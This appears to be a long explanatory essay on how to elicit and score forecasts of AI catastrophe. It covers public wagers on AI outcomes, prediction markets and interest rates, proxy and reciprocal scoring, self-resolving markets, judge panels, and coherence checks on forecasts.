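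An unresolved question leaves the stake unchanged, so 134 of the XPT's 172 questions had contributed nothing by mid-2025, including all those about extinction by 2100. In *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, Beuoy (2026) tries to shorten the wait for forecasts that people revise over time. Forecasters bet against one another by Kelly's method, and each one's bankroll is their score. Bankrolls and the market's consensus probability change whenever someone revises a forecast, even before the outcome is known. In Beuoy's simulations, this method generally distinguished a correct model from an incorrect one better than average log or Brier scores did.

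Beuoy had in mind forecasts such as a team's chance of winning during a game, which can soon be checked against the final score. With extinction by 2100, forecasters could win and lose bets against each other for decades without such a check, and the gains would go to whoever best predicted how the others would change their minds.

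## Wagers and prediction markets on AI outcomes

A grader can calculate a betting score from two published probabilities without anyone placing a bet. A real bet gives less information about a person's forecast than a published probability does. Someone who accepts an even bet that AI will pass a test might put the chance at 51% or 99%. The decision to accept can also depend on interest rates, trust and a wish to make a point, all of which affect bets on AI catastrophe.

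### Paying the pessimist first

An ordinary bet on extinction fails because whoever predicted it can't collect. The economist Bryan Caplan avoided this by paying first in a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI is likely to destroy humanity. Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* sets out the terms, which they agreed in January 2017. Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Yudkowsky has to pay if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then.

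Doubling money in 13 years is a real return of 5.5% a year. If Caplan could have earned 2% above inflation elsewhere, his $100 would have grown to $129 by 2030. He therefore gains on average if the chance of repayment is above 129/200, or about 65%, which means the chance of doom is below about 35%. If Yudkowsky discounts future money at the same rate, he gains on average only if the chance of doom is higher than that.

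The 35% figure depends heavily on the interest rate. At a 5% real return, the $100 would have grown to $189, and the break-even chance of doom falls to 6%. Caplan called the wager primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, and he thought rates that high were much more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

Yudkowsky half-jokingly hoped to exploit a pattern in his and Caplan's betting records, rather than to make money. In a comment below Caplan's post, he explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency, while Caplan kept winning. He therefore bet on the outcome he least wanted. He added that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view about the odds, so inferring "at least 35%" from it would be a mistake.

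Greg Colbourn, a donor to the campaign group PauseAI, has made two similar bets. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes the first. Vasco Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, and Colbourn promised to transfer €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. Caplan announced the second on his blog, *Bet On It*, on April 21, 2026 (*Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan, 2026). He paid Colbourn $250 and gets $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to January 1, 2030.

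| Pessimist and optimist | Years | Implied real return | Break-even chance of doom at a 2% real return | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Caplan | 13 | 5.5% | 35% | 6% |
| Colbourn and Grilo | 3.7 | 20.8% | 46% | 40% |
| Colbourn and Caplan | 3.7 | 20.6% | 46% | 40% |

The shorter bets are more informative because interest matters less over four years. Colbourn told Grilo's readers he saw about a 50% chance of never having to repay because of doom, just above the 46% threshold. Grilo put the annual risk of human extinction at one in ten million. He would have accepted the same terms if he had put the chance of doom before repayment at 30%, so his acceptance is almost no evidence of how small he thinks the risk is.

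The two men could have agreed on many other repayments. Grilo expected a 5% real return from shares, so he would have gained from any repayment above about €12,000 if he could count on getting it. With a 50% chance of doom and a 2% discount rate, Colbourn could have promised up to about €21,500. To find their probabilities, an observer would have to offer each man a series of repayments and see where he started to refuse.

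### Whether it is only a loan

In a comment on Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the world ends. He thought that without the public debate it was just a loan. This objection limits what the bets can show, because if the pessimist can borrow more cheaply from a bank, the bet is a bad deal however likely extinction is. Extinction would cancel the bank loan too. A commenter on Grilo's post estimated that if Colbourn had borrowed €10,000 at a high interest rate, he would have had to repay about €15,000 after four years, compared with the €20,000 he had promised.

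Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could only borrow against cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest, and he thought the rate could rise above 15%. Grilo answered that a pessimist should take the cheapest loans first and start betting once further loans would cost as much as betting. Both replies defend the choice to bet, but they also mean that an observer needs to know a bettor's borrowing costs to infer a probability from a bet.

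Another objection is that extra money helps a pessimist only if they spend it before the catastrophe they predict. If Colbourn kept €20,000 in reserve to be sure of repaying, he would have less to spend before 2028 than if he had never bet. If he kept nothing in reserve, Grilo would have reason to doubt that he could repay. Any safeguard that makes repayment certain, such as money held by a third party, removes the pessimist's gain. Colbourn answered that the money was for PauseAI, where he thought €10,000 now would do far more good than €20,000 in 2028. He also expected his investments to more than double if humanity survived.

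The risk of default affects the optimist's calculation in the same way as the risk of doom. Grilo needed at least a 60% chance of repayment, counting both risks. If Caplan thought Yudkowsky was only 90% likely to pay if the world survived, his break-even chance of doom at a 2% return would fall from 35% to 28%. One of Caplan's readers noted that the two risks are related, since someone who expects the world to end has less reason to protect their credit. Colbourn said he valued his reputation more than the stakes. He had considered offering his house as security, but heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract.

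Colbourn said his major motive was signaling that he took AI risk seriously. A critic replied that bets made for publicity are a worse guide to what people believe. The amounts bet are also small. Colbourn was willing to bet up to $250,000, which would have been a stronger signal, but he had trouble finding a payment guarantee that satisfied the people betting against him.

Caplan turns the loan argument against pessimists. He has never met one who was borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and he thinks they obviously would if they took their view seriously. This criticism doesn't hold for people with moderate fears. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance over 3.7 years and otherwise discounts at 2% should borrow only if the real interest rate is below about 5%, which rules out most unsecured loans. The criticism does apply to people who expect doom with near certainty, since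 they should borrow at almost any rate.

### Bets on what AI can do

Bets on capabilities avoid most of these problems because both sides expect to be around to settle. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (April 2022), Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet that AI would pass at most one of seven milestones. Four were results on tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The others were a training run costing $1 billion, a robot that could load and unload a dishwasher, and a Tesla that drove 100,000 miles without a major mistake.

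Matthew Barnett's side made two bets. The first was for $500 against $500, with a deadline of January 1, 2026. The second had a deadline of 2030 and paid them $1,500 if they won and cost them $500 if they lost, so it favored them on average if they had more than a 25% chance of winning. Barnett said openly that he expected to lose the second bet, so taking it did not mean he thought his side would probably win.

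The odds also made it hard to learn anything from people who declined the bet. Barnett and Besiroglu were responding to a post that put the chance of dangerous AI within three to seven years above 30%. To take the 2030 bet, its author would have needed to think the milestones were at least 75% likely. A critic added that staking $1,500 to win $500 would return 33% over nearly eight years, or 3.8% a year, even for someone certain to win.

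Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Tamay Besiroglu in December, years before the first deadline. By then Barnett had decided that the milestones were much easier than he had thought. He estimated that about 80% of the problems in one mathematics test needed only routine methods. He had also moved his median date for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. A commenter argued that losing so early should have led him to accept a date between 2025 and 2029. The bet decided who owed $1,000, but it did not resolve this disagreement, because the two sides had never agreed on how much the milestones showed about transformative AI.

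*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet between Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser. It lists ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-caliber discoveries. If judges find that AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average, and Marcus gains on average if that chance is lower, but they warn readers not to infer Brundage's beliefs from the odds. Both have promised to donate their full stake even if they win, so the loser mainly gives up the choice of charity.

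Caplan has found two ways to make longer bets workable. The first is to bet on economic effects that would leave people alive to pay. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes such a bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Caplan owes $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level, and otherwise wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if the combined probability of these outcomes is 17%, so the bet can't show whether he expects a boom or a collapse. The second way is to measure the stakes in shares, as Caplan agreed with Barnett in *Explosive Growth Bet*. If world output grows explosively before 2043, Caplan owes whatever $2,000 invested in the S&P 500 is then worth, so a long wait doesn't erode the prize.

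### From a price to a forecast

A prediction market lets many people bet on the same question. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* gives the example of a contract that pays $1 if more than eight inches of snow falls on New York City on a given day. If it trades at 75 cents, a trader who thinks the chance is 80% expects to make 5 cents by buying it, and a trader who thinks the chance is 70% expects to make 5 cents by buying the opposite contract for 25 cents. Trading moves the price until the money on the two sides balances, and people read a price of 75 cents as a 75% forecast.

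Market prices are least reliable as probabilities when the event is rare. Burgi, Deng and Whelan find that prices on Kalshi, a large US prediction market, show a favorite–longshot bias, meaning cheap contracts pay off less often than their prices imply. A small tendency to overstate low probabilities, combined with modest disagreement among traders, is enough to reproduce the pattern. The price of a 3-cent contract on an AI disaster would therefore probably overstate the risk that traders see.

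Many AI questions also attract too few traders to set a meaningful price. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson (2003) proposed the market scoring rule, which works with one trader or thousands. The organizer posts a starting probability, and anyone may replace the current probability with their own. When the question resolves, each trader receives the score of their probability minus the score of the one they replaced. The table shows two trades under the log score, at $100 per point.

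| Trade | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| First trader moves 50% to 20% | −$91.63 | +$47.00 |
| Second trader moves 20% to 30% | +$40.55 | −$13.35 |
| Organizer's total payment | −$51.08 | +$33.65 |

Traders can't change the probability they replace, so anyone who trades once maximizes their expected payment by entering the probability they believe. Someone who plans to trade again may gain by misleading the others first. Each trader is in effect betting against the previous one. When the payments are added up, the intermediate probabilities cancel, so the organizer pays only for the improvement from the first probability to the last, at most $69 from a 50% start. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, stresses that paying a group of forecasters therefore costs no more than paying one.

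### Why profit does not measure accuracy

In an ordinary market, a trader's profit is not a proper score. If a contract costs 50 cents, a trader who thinks the event is 60% likely and one who thinks it is 90% likely will both buy it, and if they spend the same amount, they make the same profit. The link between betting and the log score described earlier holds only for bettors who divide their whole stake according to their beliefs, which few traders do.

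Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, object that profit also depends on how much traders stake, when they buy and sell, and how prices move in between. They cite a test in which six leading AI models traded real money for 57 days. The models lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi but an average of 1.1% on Polymarket, another large market. Differences between the markets may explain part of the gap, but judging the models by profit would have led to very different conclusions on each. In a market that resolves in 2040, a trader could also buy "yes" at 5 cents and sell at 7, for a 40% gain, even if nothing had changed in AI.

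Nechepurenko and Shuvalov propose subtracting a forecaster's Brier score from the market's. If the market price is 60%, the forecaster gives 80% and the event happens, the forecaster earns 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. Copying the price always earns zero. The score is proper, but small advantages take many questions to detect. A forecaster who typically differs from the market by 15 percentage points and has a true advantage of 0.02 needs about 350 resolved questions before a grader is likely to detect it. An advantage of 0.01 requires four times as many.

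### How waiting distorts prices

A market can also show the wrong probability because traders' money earns nothing while they wait. Suppose everyone is certain that some AI event will not happen by the end of 2040. A "no" share will then pay $1 in 14 years. At an interest rate of 4%, 58 cents in the bank would grow to the same dollar, so nobody should pay more than 58 cents for the share. A few enthusiasts could therefore hold "yes" near 42%, and no well-informed trader would profit by correcting it. The highest "yes" price that isn't worth correcting rises with the deadline:

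| Deadline | Value today of a certain "no" share | Highest uncorrected "yes" price |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 96 cents | 4% |
| End of 2030 | 85 cents | 15% |
| End of 2040 | 58 cents | 42% |
| End of 2100 | 5 cents | 95% |

The price can rise even higher before less certain traders bet against it. Someone who gives the 2040 event a 10% chance values a "yes" share at about 6 cents and a "no" share at about 52 cents, so they have no reason to trade while the "yes" price is between 6 and 48 cents.

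Paying interest on bets narrows the gap. Economist Writing Every Day's *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate* welcomed Kalshi's decision to do so, noting that bettors can win only what others lose, while shareholders earn about 7% a year on average. As of December 2026, Kalshi pays 3.5% on cash and open positions, but only to eligible US users with an average balance of at least $250. If that rate lasted until 2040, the highest uncorrected price in the example would fall from 42% to about 7%, but it would still be about 37% for a trader who would otherwise earn 7% on shares.

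In March 2026, Polymarket offered 4% on only 13 listed events, with the stated aim of keeping long-term prices accurate. The events all concerned elections, national leaders or the war in Ukraine, not AI.

Paying interest can't make a market on extinction informative. A "yes" share would pay out only when nobody is left to collect, so it is worthless except to someone hoping to resell it. A "no" share pays $1 in every future where the buyer is alive, and in the other futures it is as useless as a bank deposit. An optimist and a pessimist who both intend to save their money should therefore value "no" at the same 58 cents, and the price doesn't reveal what either of them believes.

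A few such markets exist with play money. In September 2024, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a page on the site Manifold, listed a market on AI wiping out humanity before 2030 at 7%. Buying "no" at 93% would have earned 1.4% a year. A second version was at 12% but was due to close in 2027 without an outcome.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Prepaid bets reveal something about belief because the pessimist can spend the money now. Loans also give the borrower money to spend now, so in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that interest rates should show whether investors expect AI to transform the world. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. If either belief were widespread, people would lend less and want to borrow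 more, which would raise real interest rates. Long-term real rates in the United States were below 2% when they first made the argument in early 2023, and they concluded that investors expected neither outcome within the next few decades.

In the standard model behind this argument, the real interest rate is roughly the sum of people's impatience, the annual chance of extinction, and expected growth multiplied by how quickly extra income loses its value. With 1% impatience, 2% growth, a multiplier of one and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. Expected growth of 10% would raise it to 11%. A 35% chance of extinction over 13 years, the break-even figure in Yudkowsky's bet, is about 3.3% a year and would instead raise the rate from 3% to 6.3%.

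Interest rates would not reveal smaller risks. The XPT experts' 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, spread evenly over the period, would add about 0.04 percentage points to the interest rate, and ordinary news moves rates by more than that in a day. Low rates are evidence against widespread belief in imminent doom or explosive growth, but they barely help decide between estimates of 3% and 0.38%.

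High interest rates would also be ambiguous, since expected growth, expected extinction or heavy government borrowing could cause them. Some beliefs about AI would push rates down. For example, a worker who expects AI to take their job and enrich the owners of capital has a strong reason to save more.

The argument also assumes that investors who know better would correct the price. An investor who expects rates to rise can bet against long-term bonds and profit as soon as others agree, well before any catastrophe. In a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, the writer began with the similar idea that pessimists who can persuade others should be able to profit from the change of mind. But prices may move the wrong way first and wipe out the investor. The writer eventually conceded that someone who expects doom without warning, at an unpredictable time, has very little to bet on.

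## Scoring forecasts without an outcome

An organizer who wants honest forecasts of human extinction cannot wait for the outcome to score them, and cannot pay forecasters if extinction happens. Several methods avoid both problems by paying forecasters immediately, based on how their forecasts compare with something that already exists, such as other people's forecasts. These methods also work on questions that can never be settled, such as how many lives a law would have saved.

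### An estimate in place of the outcome

*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) keeps the formula of a proper score but replaces the outcome with a proxy, usually the average of everyone's forecasts. Under the Brier version, a forecaster who reports r gets a penalty of (r − q)², where q is the proxy.

Forecasters don't know the proxy q when they answer, but they have an expectation of it, m. Their expected penalty for reporting r is (r − m)² plus the variance of q. If their own report doesn't influence q, they minimize this penalty by reporting m. Reporting their true belief is therefore optimal only if they expect the proxy to match it on average. For example, someone who believes 3% but expects the group's average to be 1% minimizes their expected penalty by reporting 1%.

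Scoring against a proxy is faster than waiting for the outcome and depends less on luck. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and two people forecast 70% and 60%. The event fails to happen 30% of the time, and the worse forecast then gets the better Brier score. If the forecasts are scored against a proxy instead, the 70% forecast gets the better score whenever the proxy is above 65%. On data from a large geopolitical tournament, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues found proxy scores competitive with ordinary proper scores when there were few questions.

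The experts' median forecast of 3% for AI extinction scores better than the superforecasters' 0.38% if the proxy is above 1.69%, and worse if it is below. An organizer who uses either group's median as the proxy will therefore find that group more accurate.

### Peer prediction and the truth serum

Proxy scoring belongs to a family of methods that pay people according to how their answers relate to other people's. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 of them. The simplest pays two people if their answers match. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a computer game in which two players label the same picture. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Paying for matches therefore discourages people from sharing what only they know.

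Peer prediction, which Miller and others introduced in 2005, tries to score forecasts without an outcome by using each answer to predict another person's answer. For example, a reviewer who likes a paper has reason to think that other reviewers will like it too. The organizer converts the reviewer's verdict into a probability that another reviewer will approve, then scores that probability with a proper rule. This works only if the organizer knows what the reviewers believed beforehand and how a good or bad impression would change those beliefs.

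In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which can score answers without knowing the outcome. It asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, and gives a higher score to answers that prove more common than people predicted. If 40% of a group choose an answer that the group expected 30% to choose, everyone who chose it gains. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so each person should expect the group to underestimate how common their honest answer is. The original version needs a large group and works only when people choose from a list of answers.

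Real people have not always behaved as these theories predict. In an experiment by Gao and others, players paid by peer prediction soon coordinated on false answers that earned them more, while players who got a flat fee were more truthful. The conditions were unfavorable to peer prediction because the players repeated a simple game many times and telling the truth took no effort. Most studies of the truth serum told people that honesty would maximize their pay without explaining the formula. That assurance made answers more accurate, but it would have done so whatever formula the researchers used. Lehmann calls the evidence for this whole family of methods sparse and weak, and advises against using them in science, policy or business yet.

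Lehmann reports better results for proxy scores. Atanasov and others (2025) found that proxy scores made forecasts of low-probability events more accurate than offering no reward did, and that they worked about as well as the Brier score.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues proposed a portfolio for existential risk that relies on reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict one another's judgments. They suggest using it to score forecasts of distant events and judgments about how useful a question is or how insightful an explanation is.

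Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Reciprocal Scoring*. The organizer recruits people with strong forecasting records, splits them into two groups that cannot communicate, and asks everyone to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes.

Honesty is a good strategy here because nobody knows in advance what mistakes the other group will make. In the researchers' model, each forecaster spends effort to get an unbiased estimate of the true figure, and more effort makes the estimate more precise. Someone whose estimate is 100,000 deaths expects both the truth and the other group's average to be 100,000, so 100,000 is their best answer to both questions. A larger prize makes more effort worthwhile.

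However, the model describes only one way forecasters might behave. Suppose three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They could say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after careful work. Agreeing on any of these answers is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by switching alone. If everyone knows that one of the three always does the careful work, and expects careful work to lead others to the same figure, only 500 million remains an equilibrium. The organizer therefore depends on having some forecasters who would work hard anyway.

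Forecasters might also withhold information that only they have. Karger, Monrad and colleagues reply that in a group of 50, if each member has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, there is a 0.5% chance that all of them will miss it. But one person's discovery won't move the group's median unless others hear about it and believe it, so the argument works only for groups that share information freely.

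The researchers tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions about subjects such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather, all due to resolve at the end of the month. They analyzed answers from 1,284 people recruited online and randomly assigned to three conditions. In the Brier condition, the five most accurate forecasters won $100 each. In the reciprocal condition, the prizes went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control condition, the winners were drawn by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions. The table shows each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower values mean more accurate forecasts.

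| Group | People | Error of the middle estimate | Error of the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, reciprocal and Brier scoring did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), and both did better than the lottery. On the full range of estimates, including each person's 5th and 95th percentiles, Brier scoring did better than reciprocal scoring (p = 0.03). That difference matters for AI risk because much of the argument is about unlikely extremes.

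Lehmann points out that participants in the experiment were predicting superforecasters' answers rather than those of a group like their own, so it did not really test reciprocal scoring. People who think superforecasters are usually right will see little difference between predicting their answers and predicting the truth, which makes the experiment closer to proxy scoring with a good proxy. The superforecasters were much more accurate on these questions, but no group has shown that kind of advantage on questions about extinction.

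A second study used two separate groups, as the method calls for. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year under current policies, and how many would die under each of 13 alternatives, such as a federal mask mandate. The teams never communicated, but they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They thought a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives, over 40,000.

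Nobody can check the estimate of 40,000, because the United States did not adopt the combination. The study showed that such a tournament is feasible and that two teams can agree, but their agreement doesn't show that they were accurate. The forecasters shared a tendency to guess too low on the one part that could be checked, deaths in 2020 under current policies. Their median forecast was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. Later research on other places supported some of the ranking, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders. In a survey afterward, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes had not, though their reports differed from their beliefs by only about 15% on average.

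### Shared errors and the XPT result

Reciprocal scoring cannot penalize an error that both groups make. Suppose someone had given a 40% chance to AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026, when the best forecasters were saying 5%. After it happened, the Brier penalty would have been 0.36 for the 40% forecast and 0.90 for the 5% forecasts. Under reciprocal scoring against a group median of 5%, the penalty would have been 0.12 for the 40% forecast and zero for the 5% forecasts. A forecaster who expected that median would have reported 5% instead of their own, better estimate.

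The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts, a skill called intersubjective accuracy, gave lower estimates of existential risk.

The lower extinction estimates from forecasters with high intersubjective accuracy could mean that good forecasters see less risk. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviewed more than 40 measures for identifying skilled forecasters. Past accuracy was the best guide, followed by agreement with the crowd's forecasts, then by habits such as frequent updating, scores on intelligence and personality tests, and expertise. If intersubjective accuracy on extinction also reflects general skill, the lower estimates deserve more weight.

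Alternatively, the measure could favor people whose own views are typical. People often overestimate how many others agree with them. In the XPT, a participant who put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.01% and assumed that everyone else agreed would have missed the superforecasters' median by only 0.4 percentage points and the experts' by 3. A participant who put it at 20% and also assumed that everyone else agreed would have missed them by about 20 and 17 points. People with high estimates would then score badly at predicting others' forecasts even if they were right about the risk.

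Results on the 38 resolved questions fit the second reading slightly better. If predicting others well were a sign of general skill, and skilled people saw less risk, then people who were more accurate on the resolved questions should have given lower risk estimates, but the correlation was near zero.

Intersubjective scores are still useful for finding good forecasters sooner. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, the usual method is to recruit thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. An organizer who can't wait that long can use intersubjective scores to compare each person's forecasts with the crowd's on the day they answer. But the evidence that these scores predict accuracy comes from questions that resolved, where the crowd's forecasts were usually fairly accurate, and nobody knows whether its forecasts of AI extinction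 are too.

### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) presents a prediction market that pays traders without an outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and post their own. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the final forecast takes the place of the outcome.

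Payments follow the market scoring rule, which pays traders for improving on the forecast they replace. Each payment is an average of what the trader would get if the event happened and what they would get if it did not, weighted by the final forecast. In the earlier example of two trades, the first trader moved the probability from 50% to 20% and the second moved it to 30%. If the market closed at 25%, the first trader would receive $12.34, which is three-quarters of the $47.00 gain minus a quarter of the $91.63 loss. The second would receive 12 cents.

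Later traders treat each forecast as information, so someone trading near the end could influence the final forecast and profit from it. The last few traders therefore get a flat fee. Everyone else trades early enough that later information should outweigh any attempt to mislead. The market closes at random, so nobody knows whether they are near the end.

The number of later traders needed depends on how much each trader knows. If every trader has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, the paper's formula requires about 45 later traders to keep a trader's expectation of the final forecast within one percentage point of the trader's own belief. If the clues are right only 55% of the time, it requires about 460. Clues about extinction by 2100 are probably even weaker, which would raise the number further.

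Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium under five assumptions:

- All traders are rational, care only about their average payment, and know this about one another.
- They would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information.
- Different clues lead to different beliefs.
- Given the true answer, each trader's clue is independent of everyone else's.
- No clue is worthless, and none is close to conclusive.

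The design has one clear advantage over simple matching, because forecasters who all repeat the same number don't improve on the previous forecast and so don't get paid.

Forecasts of AI risk probably violate two of the assumptions. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people who would agree if they had the same information can't keep disagreeing once they know each other's opinions, but the XPT's experts and superforecasters kept disagreeing. Clues about AI also overlap, because people read the same papers and follow the same benchmarks. If all the traders in a market had read the same misleading paper, the market would settle on a confident but wrong forecast and pay the traders who moved it there. Srinivasan and colleagues have not yet tested their market with real traders, and they call this the most important next step.

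### Letting judges decide

Some organizers replace an unanswerable question with one about what a particular person or group will say. The XPT's organizers avoided having to define AGI by asking whether Nick Bostrom will say that it exists. An ordinary proper score can grade the answers.

The score then covers both whether AGI arrives and whether Bostrom says it has. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 12% chance, and thinks Bostrom would announce it in three-quarters of those cases, should answer 9%. Someone who gives it a 6% chance, but sees a further 3% chance that Bostrom will announce it too early, should also answer 9%. Bostrom has no duty to say anything, either. A panel is less likely than one person to fall silent or hold eccentric views, which is a reason to prefer LEAP's majority vote on AGI.

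Panels cost more, but an organizer doesn't have to convene one for every question. Lehmann notes that a proper score remains proper if the organizer applies it only with a fixed probability. An organizer could therefore collect forecasts on 50 hard questions, announce that a panel will judge five chosen at random, and pay only for those. Forecasters would still do best to answer honestly on all 50, although smaller expected payments might reduce their effort.

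In 2025, LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked experts what percentage of a panel of judges would then choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute originally reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question asked about the judges' opinions.

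The blogger titotal showed that the share of a panel someone expects to choose "rapid" differs from the probability they give rapid progress. Suppose someone thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% will if it is not. If they give rapid progress a 23% chance, they should expect a share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. If they instead expect a 23% share, they give rapid progress only a 4% chance. Someone who expects the panel to split the same way whether or not progress is rapid could also answer 23%, whatever chance they give rapid progress.

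The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Forecasters should give the average share they expect (36% in this example) to minimize their squared error, or the median (20%) to minimize their absolute error. LEAP used squared error, but few respondents are likely to have done this calculation. At least one, a superforecaster, later admitted to answering a different question from the one on the form.

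The institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It also defended the format, arguing that by 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true, while a question about the panel's vote will have a definite answer. The format also separates a stubborn expert's own view from what that expert expects colleagues to say. Titotal accepted that scoreable questions are valuable, and suggested asking experts for both their own probability and their forecast of the panel. That seems the better design, since readers want the experts' own probabilities and graders can check the panel forecasts.

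### Forecasts that contradict each other

A grader can also check one person's forecasts for contradictions, which requires neither an outcome nor anyone else's opinion. Suppose a forecaster gives a 6% chance to an AI catastrophe by 2050 and a 4% chance to one by 2100. Any catastrophe by 2050 is also a catastrophe by 2100, so the second probability can't be lower than the first. At these odds, a bettor can exploit the error by paying 4 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a catastrophe happens by 2100, and 94 cents for one that pays $1 if none happens by 2050. The two tickets cost 98 cents, and at least one of them will pay $1.

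| What happens | "By 2100" ticket | "Not by 2050" ticket | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2050 | $1 | $0 | 2 cents |
| Catastrophe between 2050 and 2100 | $1 | $1 | $1.02 |
| No catastrophe by 2100 | $0 | $1 | 2 cents |

A set of bets that makes money whatever happens is called a Dutch book. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a bettor can make one against a set of forecasts if and only if the forecasts contradict one another. The guaranteed profit measures the contradiction, so nobody needs to place the bets.

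### Revisions that drift or swing

A forecaster's revisions can be inconsistent too. Someone who expects to raise a forecast next month should raise it today, so a rational forecaster's revisions should not be predictably upward or downward on average. LEAP's forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 have risen once so far, which doesn't show inconsistency because the panelists may have learned something new. But a rise in every wave for years would suggest that they were reacting too slowly.

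A steady fall in a catastrophe forecast is harder to interpret. Suppose someone gives a 3% chance to a catastrophe by 2100, including 1% for the next ten years. If those ten years pass without a catastrophe, the forecast should fall to about 2%, and if the catastrophe happens, it should jump to 100%. The probability-weighted average is still 3%. A rational forecaster therefore expects to lower the number 99% of the time, and anyone who looks only at futures without a catastrophe will see the forecast drift down.

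Revisions can also be too large. If a rational forecaster starts at probability p, the squared changes in the forecast should add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the question resolves. A rational forecast has no predictable drift, so each revision raises the average squared forecast by the average squared change. The squared forecast starts at p² and ends at 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Its final value therefore averages p, and the total rise averages p − p². At any point before resolution, the squared changes so far should add up, on average, to the fall in q(1 − q), where q is the current forecast.

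Suppose a forecaster goes from 30% to 50%, back to 30%, up to 50% and down to 30% within a year. The squared changes add up to 0.16, out of an expected total of 0.21 by the time the question resolves, yet the forecaster is no closer to an answer. This could happen to a rational person once, but a pattern across many questions would show that they overreact to news. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021) turned this relationship into a test, which Atanasov and Himmelstein list among the ways to judge forecasting skill.

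The test is weak for rare events, because nearly all the expected movement comes from the few cases where the event happens. For a 3% forecast, the squared changes should add up to 0.029 on average. If the event doesn't happen and the forecast falls to zero in 30 equal steps, they add up to only 0.00003. A rational forecaster of AI extinction would therefore nearly always appear to move too little.

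### Coherence tests on AI forecasters

AI systems can answer thousands of related questions, so contradictions are easier to measure in their forecasts than in people's. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduces software that generates sets of related questions and tests the answers against ten rules. One rule requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%. Another requires the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, to equal the chance of both.

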